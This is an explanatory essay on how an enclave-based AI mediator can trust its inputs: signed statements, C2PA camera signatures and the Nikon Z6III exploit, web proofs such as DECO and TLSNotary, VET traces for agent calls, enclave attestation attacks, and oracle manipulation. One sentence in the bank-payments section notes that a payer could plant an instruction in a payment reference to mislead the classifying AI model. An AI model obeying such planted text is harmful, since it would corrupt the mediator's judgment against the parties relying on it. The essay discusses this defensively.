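Outside an enclave, a verifier can keep whatever it reads, so credential designers try to limit what the holder must show. In one method, selective disclosure, the issuer combines each claim with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. The holder later reveals only the claims it chooses, with their random numbers, and the verifier recomputes those hashes. The random numbers prevent the verifier from finding a hidden birthday by hashing every possible date. A zero-knowledge proof can reveal even less, for instance that revenue exceeded $1 million but not by how much.

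A mediator in an enclave needs neither technique. The seller can send the complete statement, because the program releases only what both parties agreed to release. The bank can use any standard signature scheme, and the mediator can analyse the statement with ordinary software or an AI model.

Reading everything also helps the mediator detect documents that are accurate but misleading. A mediator that sees every payer's name can spot a loan from the seller's parent company and subtract it from the revenue. It could still miss the loan if the money came through a company it did not recognise.

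*Props for Machine-Learning Security* (Juels and Koushanfar, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for a loan. An applicant runs the lender's decision model on his own bank documents. The lender receives only the decision and proof that the documents came from an approved bank and that the model produced this decision from them. Juels and Koushanfar thought purely cryptographic proofs of a model's output were practical only for small models at the time, and they regarded enclaves as a practical alternative.

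But they also point out that researchers have repeatedly extracted data from enclaves through side channels, such as traces that a computation leaves in the processor. A seller who sends a complete statement has more to lose from such an attack than one who sends a zero-knowledge proof. The seller could redact customers' names before sending the statement, but might also redact the parent company. Juels and Koushanfar propose telling the recipient which program did the redacting and letting the recipient reject the result.

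### Certified inputs without an enclave

Certified inputs, the exception that Goldreich allows, are harder to use in secure multi-party computation without an enclave. The other participants are not allowed to see the document, so they cannot check its signature directly. Instead, the holder has to prove in zero knowledge that a hidden value carries the authority's signature. The proof must also show that this same value enters the computation, or a seller could prove that it holds a statement for $1 million and then enter $2 million.

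*Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) describes an open-source framework that combines credentials with encrypted computation. In the experiment, one party had images of handwritten digits and the other had a neural network to recognise them. The network's owner showed a credential from an authority to prove that it was a data scientist. The paper also proposes handling the network like a credential, so that the image owner could tell it was the right network.

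Hall and colleagues measured the time and data transfer needed to recognize the digits by computing on encrypted data. One configuration took 4.17 seconds and sent 270 kilobytes. When the image owner ran more of the network's layers unencrypted on its own machine, the time dropped to 97 milliseconds and the data to 140 kilobytes, but this exposed more of the network to copying. They did not time the credential check separately. They acknowledge that confidence in the network still depends on the authority behind the credential.

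In an enclave, the signature check runs on unencrypted data in protected memory and adds almost nothing to the running time. The issuer bears the main burden. A bank would have to sign its statements in a form that software can check, keep its private key safe and maintain a list of revocations, although it earns nothing from the sale.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Some facts are not in any institution's records but can be measured. Suppose a company selling used servers claims they are in good condition. It could send the mediator photographs signed by the camera that took them. The issuer is then the camera, and the mediator has to trust the camera's manufacturer.

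Most camera makers that offer signed photos follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The camera holds a private key and a certificate. When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to the picture. Canon scheduled its system to launch in May 2026 and says its manifests include the time, location, equipment and camera settings. Reuters tested two Canon models beforehand and found that they produced the signed data reliably.

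Compatible editing programs add their own entries to the record. DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* notes that the chain of evidence breaks if somebody edits the file with other software or removes the record.

Canon cautions that the time of capture comes from the camera's own clock and may be wrong, so its system also obtains timestamps from independent authorities. These show that the file existed by a certain time, but the photographer could have taken the picture much earlier.

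A cheat could also photograph a fake picture displayed on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* guards against this by checking that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject. As of December 2026, photographers pay $24.99 a year for the signing licence. Sony states that its service "does not verify whether what the photo is claimed to show is true."

### How a Nikon camera signed pictures it had not taken

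Nikon added C2PA signatures to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. It aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work must be highly trustworthy. By 4 September, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to get a signature for a picture taken with another camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes his method.

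1. Horshack took a picture with a second Z6III that could not sign, and moved its memory card to the camera that could.
2. He switched on the multiple exposure mode, which merges several shots into one, and selected the picture on the card as the first shot.
3. He took the second shot with the lens cap on, so it was completely black. The camera's "Light" setting keeps the brighter of the two shots at each point, so the black frame changed nothing.
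4. The camera signed the merged picture, and the signature passed the online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard.

Nikon suspended the service. Over the following weeks, Horshack created an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and got his camera to sign that too. Nikon then emailed its users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. In the email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance."

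Horshack got the camera to sign a file from the memory card without stealing a key or breaking the signature scheme. The camera's firmware sent the file to the signing function, which signed it as though it came from the sensor. Everyone who relied on the signature believed that the camera had taken the picture, but the signature proved only that the picture had passed through the camera.

Revoking the certificates did not fully solve the problem. Owners who already had one could keep signing new pictures as long as they did not connect the camera to Nikon's cloud service. The common verification tools could check for revocation but did not by default, so they continued to accept Horshack's pictures. The pictures failed when he forced the check. A mediator that used such a tool with its default settings would have accepted the picture of the flying pug.

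The revocation also hurt honest photographers, because people could no longer use a valid signature to tell their pictures from forgeries. In its report on Canon's launch, DOCMA said Nikon was still working on such functions.

### What a valid signature leaves open

An input can pass every check in the list above and still mislead the mediator.

| What goes wrong | Example | What the mediator can do |
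|---|---|---|
| The issuer is mistaken or bribed | The bank credits another customer's $1 million to the seller, or an employee accepts money to issue a false statement | Require a second, independent source |
| Someone has stolen the issuer's key | A thief signs a statement for a company that never had an account at the bank | Reject the key once the bank has revoked it |
| The document is about someone else | The seller submits the statement of a more successful sister company | Ask the agent to sign a nonce, which fails if the sister company lends its key |
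| The document is out of date | The seller did earn $2 million last quarter, but its largest customer has since left | Set a maximum age and ask for newer statements |
| The scene is staged | The seller photographs a neighbour's servers and presents them as its own | Compare serial numbers with purchase records |

A stolen key can do damage even after the bank discovers the theft, because the thief can backdate forged statements. The bank then has to revoke everything the key has ever signed, including genuine statements. Independent timestamps reduce the damage, because the thief cannot have forged a statement that a time-stamping authority registered before the theft.

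Documents can be staged, just as photographs can. The seller could pay $1 million to a friendly company, which returns the money as payment for consulting services. The bank correctly records a payment from a customer, and its signature is valid. The mediator would have to notice the matching outgoing payment, but the seller could make that payment from an account at another bank and withhold that account's statement. No check on the submitted statements would reveal the omission.

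Signatures change the incentives described by the theory of mediated agreements. A seller can falsify an unsigned figure for free, but falsifying a signed one requires bribing an employee, stealing a key or staging a transaction, each of which costs money and risks prosecution. The lie is profitable only if it raises the price by more than this cost.

Suppose the buyer pays $2 more for every extra dollar of quarterly revenue. If the seller sent $1 million to an accomplice who returned it as revenue, the price would rise by $2 million, and the seller would pay only bank fees, tax on the apparent income and the accomplice's fee. The fraud would be profitable unless the seller expected a heavy penalty. If the buyer paid only five cents more per dollar, the same fraud would raise the price by $50,000 and would probably not be worth the trouble. The parties can limit the risk by capping how much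 of the price depends on any one document, much as Stephenson and colleagues limit the value of an invention to what the enclave can protect.

### Claims that nobody can sign

A signature is useful only if the signer knows the fact and has no interest in misstating it. The seller could sign a statement of its lowest acceptable price, but the signed statement would be no better evidence than the number the seller typed in.

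The claim that the seller has sold no other copy of the model also lacks a suitable signer. A bank could confirm that no payment from another customer reached one account, but the seller could have taken payment elsewhere or given the model away. A notary could certify that the seller made the claim on a given day. The buyer could use this certificate in court if a second copy turned up, so it might deter the seller from lying, but it would not help the mediator detect a lie. The 94% accuracy figure has no suitable signer either, unless an independent laboratory has tested the model on the buyer's task.

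For many other claims, a suitable organization could sign the records but doesn't. Hospitals, brokers and payment companies hold records that a mediator could use, and customers can usually view them by logging in to a website. Juels and Koushanfar explain that the encrypted connection protects the data on its way to the customer but leaves no signature that the customer could show to anyone else. The same is true of a bank that shows customers their statements online without signing them.

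## Data fetched from a named website under attestation

A seller whose bank does not sign statements can log in to the bank's website and see last quarter's payments, but proving to somebody else what the page showed is difficult. Anyone can fake a screenshot or edit a saved page. Even a complete recording of the encrypted connection is not proof, because the seller could have written part of it.

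### Why the customer could have written the page

Browsers connect to https addresses using Transport Layer Security (TLS). Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the site presents its certificate and signs part of the exchange so that the browser can verify the site's identity. The two sides also agree on a secret, from which both derive the same session keys.

The site signs nothing after the handshake. Each side encrypts its messages with the session keys and attaches a tag, a short string computed from the message and a key. The receiver recomputes the tag to check that nobody changed the message on the way.

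The tag convinces the customer that the page came from the bank, because only she and the bank have the key and she knows that she did not write the page. Other people cannot rule out that she wrote it, because she could encrypt a page that shows revenue of $20 million, compute a valid tag and insert the page into her recording. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) explains that a zero-knowledge proof about the recording would not help, because she could correctly prove that the recording decrypts to a page with high revenue even if she had written the page herself.

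Developers of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and pay out money according to fixed rules, met this problem early. A smart contract has no internet connection, so it needs an oracle, a service that supplies outside facts. Hacking Distributed's *Town Crier* (2017) gives the example of a contract that pays Alice $100 if her flight is late. Somebody has to look up the flight on a tracking website and pass on the answer, and the contract has no way to check whether that person changed it.

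Websites could solve the problem by signing their pages, as a bank can sign its statements. Zhang and colleagues object that this would let each site decide which data its users may export. They and others have therefore looked for methods that work with any ordinary TLS site without its cooperation.

### An enclave that logs in for the customer

Researchers at the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts presented an oracle called Town Crier in 2016 and opened it to Ethereum users a year later. Town Crier runs the browser's side of the connection in an enclave, which keeps the session keys from the customer.

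1. The customer checks the enclave's attestation. She encrypts her request, including her password if the site needs one, so that only the enclave can read it.
2. The enclave opens a TLS connection to the site and checks the site's certificate. The machine's operating system carries the traffic, but the handshake and the encryption run inside the enclave.
3. The enclave logs in, fetches the page and extracts the answer.
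4. It signs the request and the answer together. The attestation shows that the signing key belongs to the Town Crier program.

The result is an attested data feed. Hacking Distributed explains that the designers treat the operating system as another hostile network, which TLS was built to withstand. The operator can block the connection but cannot read or alter the page.

The operator could still give the enclave a false request, such as one for a different flight. Town Crier does not check for this and answers false requests too. But it signs the request along with the answer, so the recipient can compare the signed request with the one it sent and discard the answer if they differ.

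Users of this design must trust the chip manufacturer, the published program and the website. According to Town Crier's documentation, the user's password stays hidden from the operator. Zhang and colleagues put the running time at about 0.6 seconds for an application similar to one of their own.

The enclave holds the password and the page in readable form, so an attacker who breaks into it gets both. Using several enclaves would protect against false answers, since the recipient could require them to agree, but an attacker would still need to break into only one of them to get the password.

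### Splitting the session key

DECO needs no enclave. The customer and a verifier act together as the browser, and neither has the complete key while the page is in transit. The site runs ordinary TLS and needs no changes.

The handshake uses a fixed point G on an elliptic curve. Multiplying G by a secret number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to get the number back from the result. Normally, the site chooses a secret s and sends s·G, the customer chooses c and sends c·G, and both can then compute s·c·G. In DECO, the verifier also chooses a secret, v, and gives v·G to the customer. She adds it to her own value and sends (c + v)·G to the site. The secret of the connection is now

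s·(c + v)·G = s·c·G + s·v·G

The site can compute the whole sum, but the customer can compute only the first part and the verifier only the second. If we use plain numbers instead of points, with s = 5, c = 3 and v = 4, the site gets 35, the customer 15 and the verifier 20.

The customer and the verifier then use secure two-party computation to derive the session keys from their two parts without revealing the parts to each other. In the simpler of the two TLS variants that DECO supports, the customer gets the encryption key and half of the key for the tags, and the verifier gets the other half.

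1. The customer writes her request, including her password. She and the verifier jointly compute its tag, which does not reveal the request to the verifier, and she sends it to the site.
2. The site returns the page, encrypted and tagged.
3. The customer gives the verifier the encrypted page and her half of the tag key.
4. Only now does the verifier give her its own half, and she checks the tag.
5. She shows the verifier part of the page or proves a statement about it in zero knowledge.

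The customer cannot forge a page before step 3, because she has only half the key and cannot compute a valid tag. After step 4 she has the whole key, but she has already committed to the encrypted page.

The verifier learns which site the customer used and whether the statement is true, but not her password or the rest of the page. If the buyer's own agent is the verifier, the buyer has to trust only the bank and the cryptography. Anyone who did not take part also has to trust the verifier, which could have helped forge the page by handing over its half of the key early.

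Zhang and colleagues tested DECO on two rented servers with eight virtual processor cores each. When both were in the same region, the handshake took 0.37 seconds and computing the tag took 0.13 seconds. With one server in Ohio and the other in Oregon, these steps slowed to 2.85 and 2.52 seconds because they require many messages back and forth. In that setup, the servers also needed about 13.5 seconds of preparation, which they could finish before the customer connected to the site.

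Generating the zero-knowledge proof takes the longest. A student's proof that she was over 18, based on a university web page, took 3.7 seconds to generate. The most complex application, a confidential bet on a share price, took 13 seconds to generate the proof and 13.8 seconds in total, or a total of 18.6 seconds when run between Ohio and Oregon. The verifier could check either proof in a hundredth of a second.

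### Notaries and current running times

Companies often sell systems of this kind as zkTLS. These systems produce web proofs, cryptographic proofs that given data came from a given website over an encrypted connection. Juels and Koushanfar regard DECO as the first such system.

TLSNotary is an open-source system in which a notary takes the verifier's role. The notary signs a commitment to the recorded connection, and the customer can later show selected parts of the recording to anyone who trusts the notary. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper, TLSNotary worked only with outdated versions of TLS.

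In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) tested a newer release on calls to AI services. They say its notary learns neither the content of the connection nor which site the customer contacted. A single short exchange with a small model took 2.93 seconds with a notary, including setup, and 0.90 seconds without one.

The running time depends mainly on how much data passes through the connection. The public notary in their test accepted at most 4 kilobytes of uploads and 16 kilobytes of downloads per session, and their own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes each way. If a bank's website used 200 bytes to list a payment, 16 kilobytes would hold about 80 payments. A busy company would have to split the quarter's payments across several sessions and show that it had left none out.

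### A verifier that relays the traffic

A verifier can also avoid most of the joint computation by standing between the customer and the site.

1. The customer connects to the site through the verifier, which passes on the encrypted messages and keeps a copy.
2. She commits herself to the session key before the page arrives.
3. The site sends the page, and the verifier records it before passing it on.
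4. The customer opens part of the recorded page or proves a statement about it.

The customer has the complete key in this design and could forge a page, but the forgery would not appear in the verifier's copy. The commitment in step 2 is necessary because of a weakness that Zhang and colleagues describe in GCM, a common TLS variant. Someone who knows the key to an encrypted message can find a second key that decrypts the same message to different text and still passes the tag check. Without the commitment, the customer could wait for the page and then choose a key that suited her.

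The verifier sees the site's address and the amount of traffic but not the content. The design depends on the verifier being honest and on nobody tampering with traffic between the verifier and the site. A customer who controls a router on that route could insert a forged page, and the verifier would record it as coming from the site.

Relaying would save little time if the customer still needed a long zero-knowledge proof, because the joint computation accounted for only 5.4 of the 18.6 seconds that the share-price bet took between Ohio and Oregon. A customer who can show the page to a mediator in an enclave does not need the proof, so she would wait for little more than the time it takes to send the traffic through the relay. Grigor and colleagues measured a related design, in which the relay is an enclave that reads the traffic, as Town Crier does, and found that it added at most 20% to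 the time of a direct call.

### From the seller's login to a yes or no

Juels and Koushanfar combine such an oracle with an AI model in what they call a protected pipeline. The oracle shows where the data came from, and a pinned model then processes it. Pinning means that the parties specify the model and its settings in advance and can check that this model produced the output. The specification must include any preprocessing and random seeds, since the same model can give different answers under different settings.

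Suppose the buyer of the trained model wants to know whether customers paid the seller at least $2 million between 1 July and 30 September. A pinned model could be useful here because bank data requires some judgement, such as deciding whether a payment is revenue or a loan. The simplest arrangement is for the mediator to fetch the data itself.

1. The parties agree on the bank's web address, the pages to fetch, the dates, the model that will classify the payments and the $2 million threshold. All of these go into the program, so the measurement covers them.
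2. The seller's agent checks the attestation and sends the mediator an encrypted login, preferably one that can view the account but not make payments. If the bank also asks for a one-time code, the agent forwards that too.
3. The mediator connects to the bank, checks its certificate and logs in.
4. It checks that the account belongs to the seller and downloads every payment between the two dates.
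5. The model sorts the payments. For example, the account might have received $2.6 million, including a loan of $500,000 from the seller's parent company, and paid $50,000 in refunds. This leaves revenue of $2.05 million.
6. The mediator outputs "yes" and deletes the login and the payments.

The buyer should be allowed only one question. If the buyer knew that the revenue was between zero and $4 million and could choose a new threshold after each answer, ten questions would narrow it to a range of about $4,000.

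A seller may hesitate to give a bank password even to an enclave, and the bank may block a login from an unfamiliar data centre. Having the mediator act as the verifier in DECO avoids both problems. The seller's agent logs in from its usual computer while the mediator holds half of the key. TLS uses separate keys for the two directions, so the agent can afterwards give the mediator the key to the page but not the key to the login request. The mediator can then read the whole page without a zero-knowledge proof, and the enclave never holds the password.

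The bank may object to either arrangement, since it has not agreed to the export and may not notice it. Zhang and colleagues write that American federal courts have not treated breaching a website's terms of service as a crime in itself, but users and oracles risk civil penalties.

### Proofs about an agent's own calls

The agents that negotiate through the mediator may rely on outside services. For example, the seller's agent might run on a rented server and use a commercial AI model to estimate what the trained model is worth. Whoever controls the server could replace the estimate before it reaches the mediator.

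Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) to detect this. The agent's developer publishes a document that lists the AI model and every outside service the agent uses, with the method for checking each one. The document's hash becomes the agent's identity. Each output comes with proofs for the calls that led to it, and anyone can compare these proofs with the document.

The team timed calls to five AI models, using 500-byte requests and one-kilobyte replies. The table gives the average time per message in seconds.

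| Model | Direct call | Enclave relay | TLSNotary, 1st message | TLSNotary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

Grigor and colleagues say that web proofs typically take less than three times as long as a direct call. This holds for the first message, but by the 32nd message four of the five models exceeded it, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long as a direct call. An agent resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the notary processes more data every time. They suggest summarising older messages to keep the conversation short. Checking a bank account once is more like sending the first message.

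They also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that fetches public market prices through an enclave relay and uses web proofs for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the relay also handled the model calls. They accepted the delay because the calls contained an access key and possibly secret instructions, which the relay could have read.

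VET assumes that outside services work correctly and does not check whether the agent gave them true information. If the seller's agent tells the AI model that revenue was $20 million, the proof will correctly show that a well-known model gave a high estimate. The mediator would have to read the request and check the revenue figure separately.

The person who runs the agent can also repeat a call and keep only the best answer. If one estimate in ten is very high, a seller who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one very high estimate with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET does not prevent this. The mediator could make the call itself and accept the first answer.

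### Genuine pages that mislead

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that an oracle can show that a program obtained a weather report from a particular website, but not that it is raining. The survey adds that a source's trustworthiness is often good evidence that its data is right. The strength of that evidence depends on who can influence what the page shows.

**Text the user can edit.** Many websites display whatever their users enter. If the seller records its sales in an online accounting service, it can add an invoice for $1 million, and a web proof will show that the invoice came from the service. A bank's list of payments is better evidence because the bank fills in the amounts. But the payer usually writes the payment reference, so an accomplice can label a loan as a licence fee, or could even write an instruction to the AI model that classifies the payments. Juels and Koushanfar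 argue that authenticated sources leave an attacker less room to manipulate a model's input, which is true of the amounts but much less so of the references. The program should therefore rely on fields that the bank controls and treat the others as unverified claims by the seller.

A web proof of a bank balance shows the balance only at the moment the site sent the page. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a seller could borrow $2 million for one day for about $550, obtain the proof and repay the loan. The mediator can ask for the average balance over 90 days instead. The one-day loan would add only about $22,000 to that average, and raising the average by the full $2 million would cost about $49,000 in interest. Such a loan is easier to spot in a list of payments than in a balance, provided the mediator also sees the repayment.

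The seller could also keep a genuine proof from a day when the data favored them and submit it months later. Grigor and colleagues admit that their system does not prevent such replays, and they suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or public random numbers. A mediator can determine when the page arrived if it fetches the page itself or takes part in the connection as a verifier.

Text from a website can mislead when it is shown out of context. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank customer, Bob, who wants to prove a higher balance than he has. He sends the bank's customer service a message containing the text "balance": $5000, then opens his list of messages, where the bank's site displays the text. He reveals only that text to the verifier, who sees that it came from the bank but not that it comes from Bob's message rather than his account balance.

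To prevent this, the verifier has to learn where on the page the characters appeared. Proving the position of every item in zero knowledge would be slow, so in DECO the customer's computer picks out the relevant part of the page and proves only that this part has the form the site uses for real balances. That form might include a special character that the site never allows in messages. This is safe only if the verifier knows the site's format well, and a redesign could invalidate the check. A mediator in an enclave can read the entire page and detect that the characters are part of a message.

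### Forged attestations

If the mediator receives its data from a separate feed, it relies on the feed's attestation. An attacker who has extracted a chip's attestation key can forge that attestation and send the mediator any revenue figure without contacting the bank.

*SGAxe* showed that this could happen with Intel's SGX, the enclave technology that Town Crier used. The researchers retrieved the secret attestation key by attacking the enclaves that Intel supplies for attestation, and were then able to pass off fake enclaves as genuine. They studied the consequences for two applications, one of which was Town Crier.

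Three attacks published in autumn 2025 affected more recent server processors. All three require physical access to the machine.

- Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exposed the contents of SGX enclaves and defeated attestation on AMD's protected virtual machines. The equipment cost about $50.
- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an SGX attestation key from a server that Intel's own checks still rated as trustworthy.
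- TEE.fail, mainly from the same two universities, extracted attestation keys from newer servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The researchers used them to forge attestations for Intel's protected virtual machines and to undermine those for Nvidia's graphics processors.

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no mitigations. Users have not abandoned the technology despite the attacks. According to the current version of *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (August 2026), builders of nearly half of all Ethereum blocks use trusted computing.

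In the sale of the trained model, the seller must not have physical access to the machine. Renting a server from a large cloud company helps, because a seller who wanted to cheat would need an accomplice in its data centre. But a standard attestation shows that a chip is genuine, not where it is, so a seller could buy a server with the same kind of chip, extract its key and forge a report that appears to come from the cloud. The buyer's agent should therefore also check that the chip's identity is on a list of machines that the cloud company confirms are in its data centres.

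A web proof adds a second barrier, because a seller with a stolen attestation key would still need the notary's help or its signing key. The notary can also run in an enclave. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, this increased the time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds. An attacker who broke into that enclave could sign false recordings but could not read the customer's data, because the notary never receives it in readable form. The two barriers are independent only if the seller cannot physically reach the notary's machine.

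## Facts reported by several parties

A web proof or an attested data feed helps only if some website holds the fact. Nobody keeps an official record of what it costs to rent a graphics processor for an hour, or of whether a ceasefire covers a particular militia. A mediator that needs such a fact can ask several people and compare their answers.

### The median of 21 reporters

Suppose the buyer of the trained model pays partly in computing time, and the mediator has to convert this into dollars at the going rate for an Nvidia H100. It asks 21 reporters, each of whom looks up rental offers and sends a signed figure. If all were honest, they would report $2.00, $2.01 and so on up to $2.20. The average and the median (the eleventh figure from the bottom) would both be $2.10.

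The seller wants a different rate and corrupts some of the reporters, who all report $100. The table shows the worst case, in which the corrupt reporters would otherwise have given the lowest figures.

| Corrupt reporters | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.10 | $2.10 |
| 1 | $6.77 | $2.11 |
| 6 | $30.09 | $2.16 |
| 10 | $48.75 | $2.20 |
| 11 | $53.41 | $100.00 |

One liar can make the average useless. With 21 reporters, 10 liars can raise the median to the highest honest figure but no further, because the 11th figure from the bottom still comes from an honest reporter. With 11 liars, the seller can set the median at will.

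Fewer corrupt reporters may be enough if some reports never arrive. A mediator that insists on all 21 reports lets a single silent reporter block the sale, so suppose it goes ahead with the first 15. A cloud operator who colludes with the seller can hold back six honest reports, so that eight corrupt reporters make up a majority of the 15 received. If at most six reporters are corrupt, the 15 honest ones are enough to proceed, and the corrupt ones are a minority of any 15 reports. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes committees of this kind as a common oracle design and gives "less than one-third" as a typical limit on malicious members, which allows at most six among 21 reporters.

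These numbers hold only if the reporters work independently. If 15 of them copy their figure from the same price comparison site, whoever edits that site controls the median. One person could also run 11 reporters under different names, so the parties should agree on a list of known reporters and include it in the measured program.

### Mango Markets and the price that was real

A median offers no protection if someone changes the fact being reported. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains that he traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's token, MNGO. He held perpetuals, contracts whose value follows the token's price, and Mango Markets accepted them as collateral. When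 the price rose, he could borrow far more against them, and prosecutors say he never intended to repay.

The price feed did its job. MNGO really was trading at the inflated price, so 21 honest reporters would have returned the same figure.

As with a borrowed bank balance, averaging over time makes this kind of manipulation more expensive. A trader who pushes a price to ten times its normal level for half an hour raises the 24-hour average by only 19%. To move it further, the trader has to keep buying from everyone who wants to sell at the inflated price. But an average reacts slowly to real changes, so after a crash the lender would overvalue its customers' collateral for hours.

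After a ten-day trial in 2024, a jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. The Justice Department called the case its first involving open-market manipulation in cryptocurrency. On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reported that the judge found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made false representations to the platform, and that prosecutors could retry the two vacated charges.

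The judge reasoned that the platform itself had measured the collateral's value, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue." Mango Markets also had no terms of service that forbade his conduct. Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay, and that the platform's user guide stated what borrowers had to do until they repaid the loan. Parties to a mediated agreement can avoid some of this uncertainty by also stating in ordinary language which conduct they forbid.

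### Staked votes and the cost of corrupting them

For a yes-or-no question, taking the median amounts to a majority vote. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (Pasdar, Dong and Lee, 2021) describes oracles in which voters stake money on their answers. Voters whose answers match the outcome earn a reward, and the others pay a penalty.

UMA is an oracle of this type that settles disputed bets for Polymarket, a site where users bet on real-world events. UMA holds a vote only if somebody objects to the proposed answer.

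1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a bond.
2. Other people have a fixed period in which to challenge the answer, also with a bond. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. If challenges escalate the dispute, the holders of UMA's tokens vote. Each token counts as one vote.
4. Holders who voted with the minority pay a penalty.

Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. When one does, UMA pays voters for agreeing with each other, because there is no independent way to check which answer is true. Pasdar and colleagues connect such schemes with the Nash equilibrium, in which no voter can gain by changing only their own vote. A unanimous vote meets this definition whether the chosen answer is true or false.

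The system is secure only if corrupting the vote costs more than it earns. Suppose that honest holders vote with 20 million tokens, which trade at $1 each. An attacker buys slightly more than 20 million other tokens, wins the vote and sells them again. If the scandal has cut the price to 70 cents by then, the attack has cost about $6 million rather than $20 million, ignoring any price rise during the buying. The attack is then profitable if the false answer is worth $10 million to the attacker, but not if it is worth $4 million. The attacker can also use the same tokens to vote on every other question open at the time, so three false answers worth $4 million each would make the attack profitable.

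Bribing voters can be much cheaper than buying tokens. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe that may cost nothing. If a voter earns $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise, the attacker promises $11 to everyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if that answer loses.

| | The truth wins | The falsehood wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | $10 | $0 |
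| Vote for the falsehood | $11 | $10 |

Each voter earns more by voting for the falsehood, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker needs enough money to make the promise credible, and could lock that money in a smart contract.

### Disputed bets on Polymarket

In March 2025, a single actor used 25% of the voting power to settle a $7 million contract in a questionable way, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test*. The contract was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. The vote result was "Yes," although the two countries had not signed a deal.

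A holder with a quarter of the votes needs only slightly more than a third of the rest to win a majority. The penalty for minority voters helps such a holder, because it gives small holders a reason to guess how large ones will vote.

Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, suggests that concentrated votes and conflicts of interest are common. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. The reporters linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in over 300 disputes within a year, or nearly one in five. Voters therefore had an opportunity to cheat, but the figures don't measure how often they took it, and a large holder may be right. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence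 of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost their bets.

One voter, who calls himself Scout, admitted that he routinely bet on contracts while voting on them. He argued that this made him more careful, since voters with nothing at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. That may be true, but a voter with a large bet also has a reason to look for arguments that support the answer that pays him. The cost-of-corruption condition has to include winnings from such bets in the gain from a false answer.

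Two large disputes in 2026 were mainly about wording. In one, people had traded a Polymarket contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds more than 800,000 bitcoins, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal put the contract's trading volume at over $60 million, and Frances, in *Polymarket Is Refusing to Pay Out on an $80 Million Bitcoin Bet*, put it at over $80 million. Everyone accepted that the sale had happened in time, but nobody had publicly confirmed it before the deadline.

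Polymarket proposed "No." Frances reports that Polymarket added a note to the contract after the conflict arose, saying that later confirmation did not count, and that several traders accused it of unfairly changing the rules partway through. After two challenges, the question went to UMA's token holders, and the price of a "Yes" share fell below one cent.

Two weeks later, traders were disputing whether an interim agreement with Iran met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

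A mediator's program should therefore define its terms before anyone has a stake in the answer. The Strategy contract, for instance, could have set one deadline for the sale and a later one for the evidence.

### Two experts who know the same thing

A mediator can ask two people who know the answer, rather than a crowd, even if both would like to lie. Suppose the trained model is worth $1 million if the seller had a licence for its training data and $400,000 if not. Two of the seller's engineers know whether it had one, and each will get 1% of the sale price as a bonus. If the mediator asked only one of them, that engineer would claim there was a licence either way.

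The mediator asks both engineers separately. If they agree, it sets the price accordingly, and if they disagree, it cancels the sale. Suppose there was no licence and one engineer expects the other to admit it. She earns $4,000 if she admits it too and nothing if she lies. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although nobody has checked either report and the mediator can't tell which of two conflicting reports is false.

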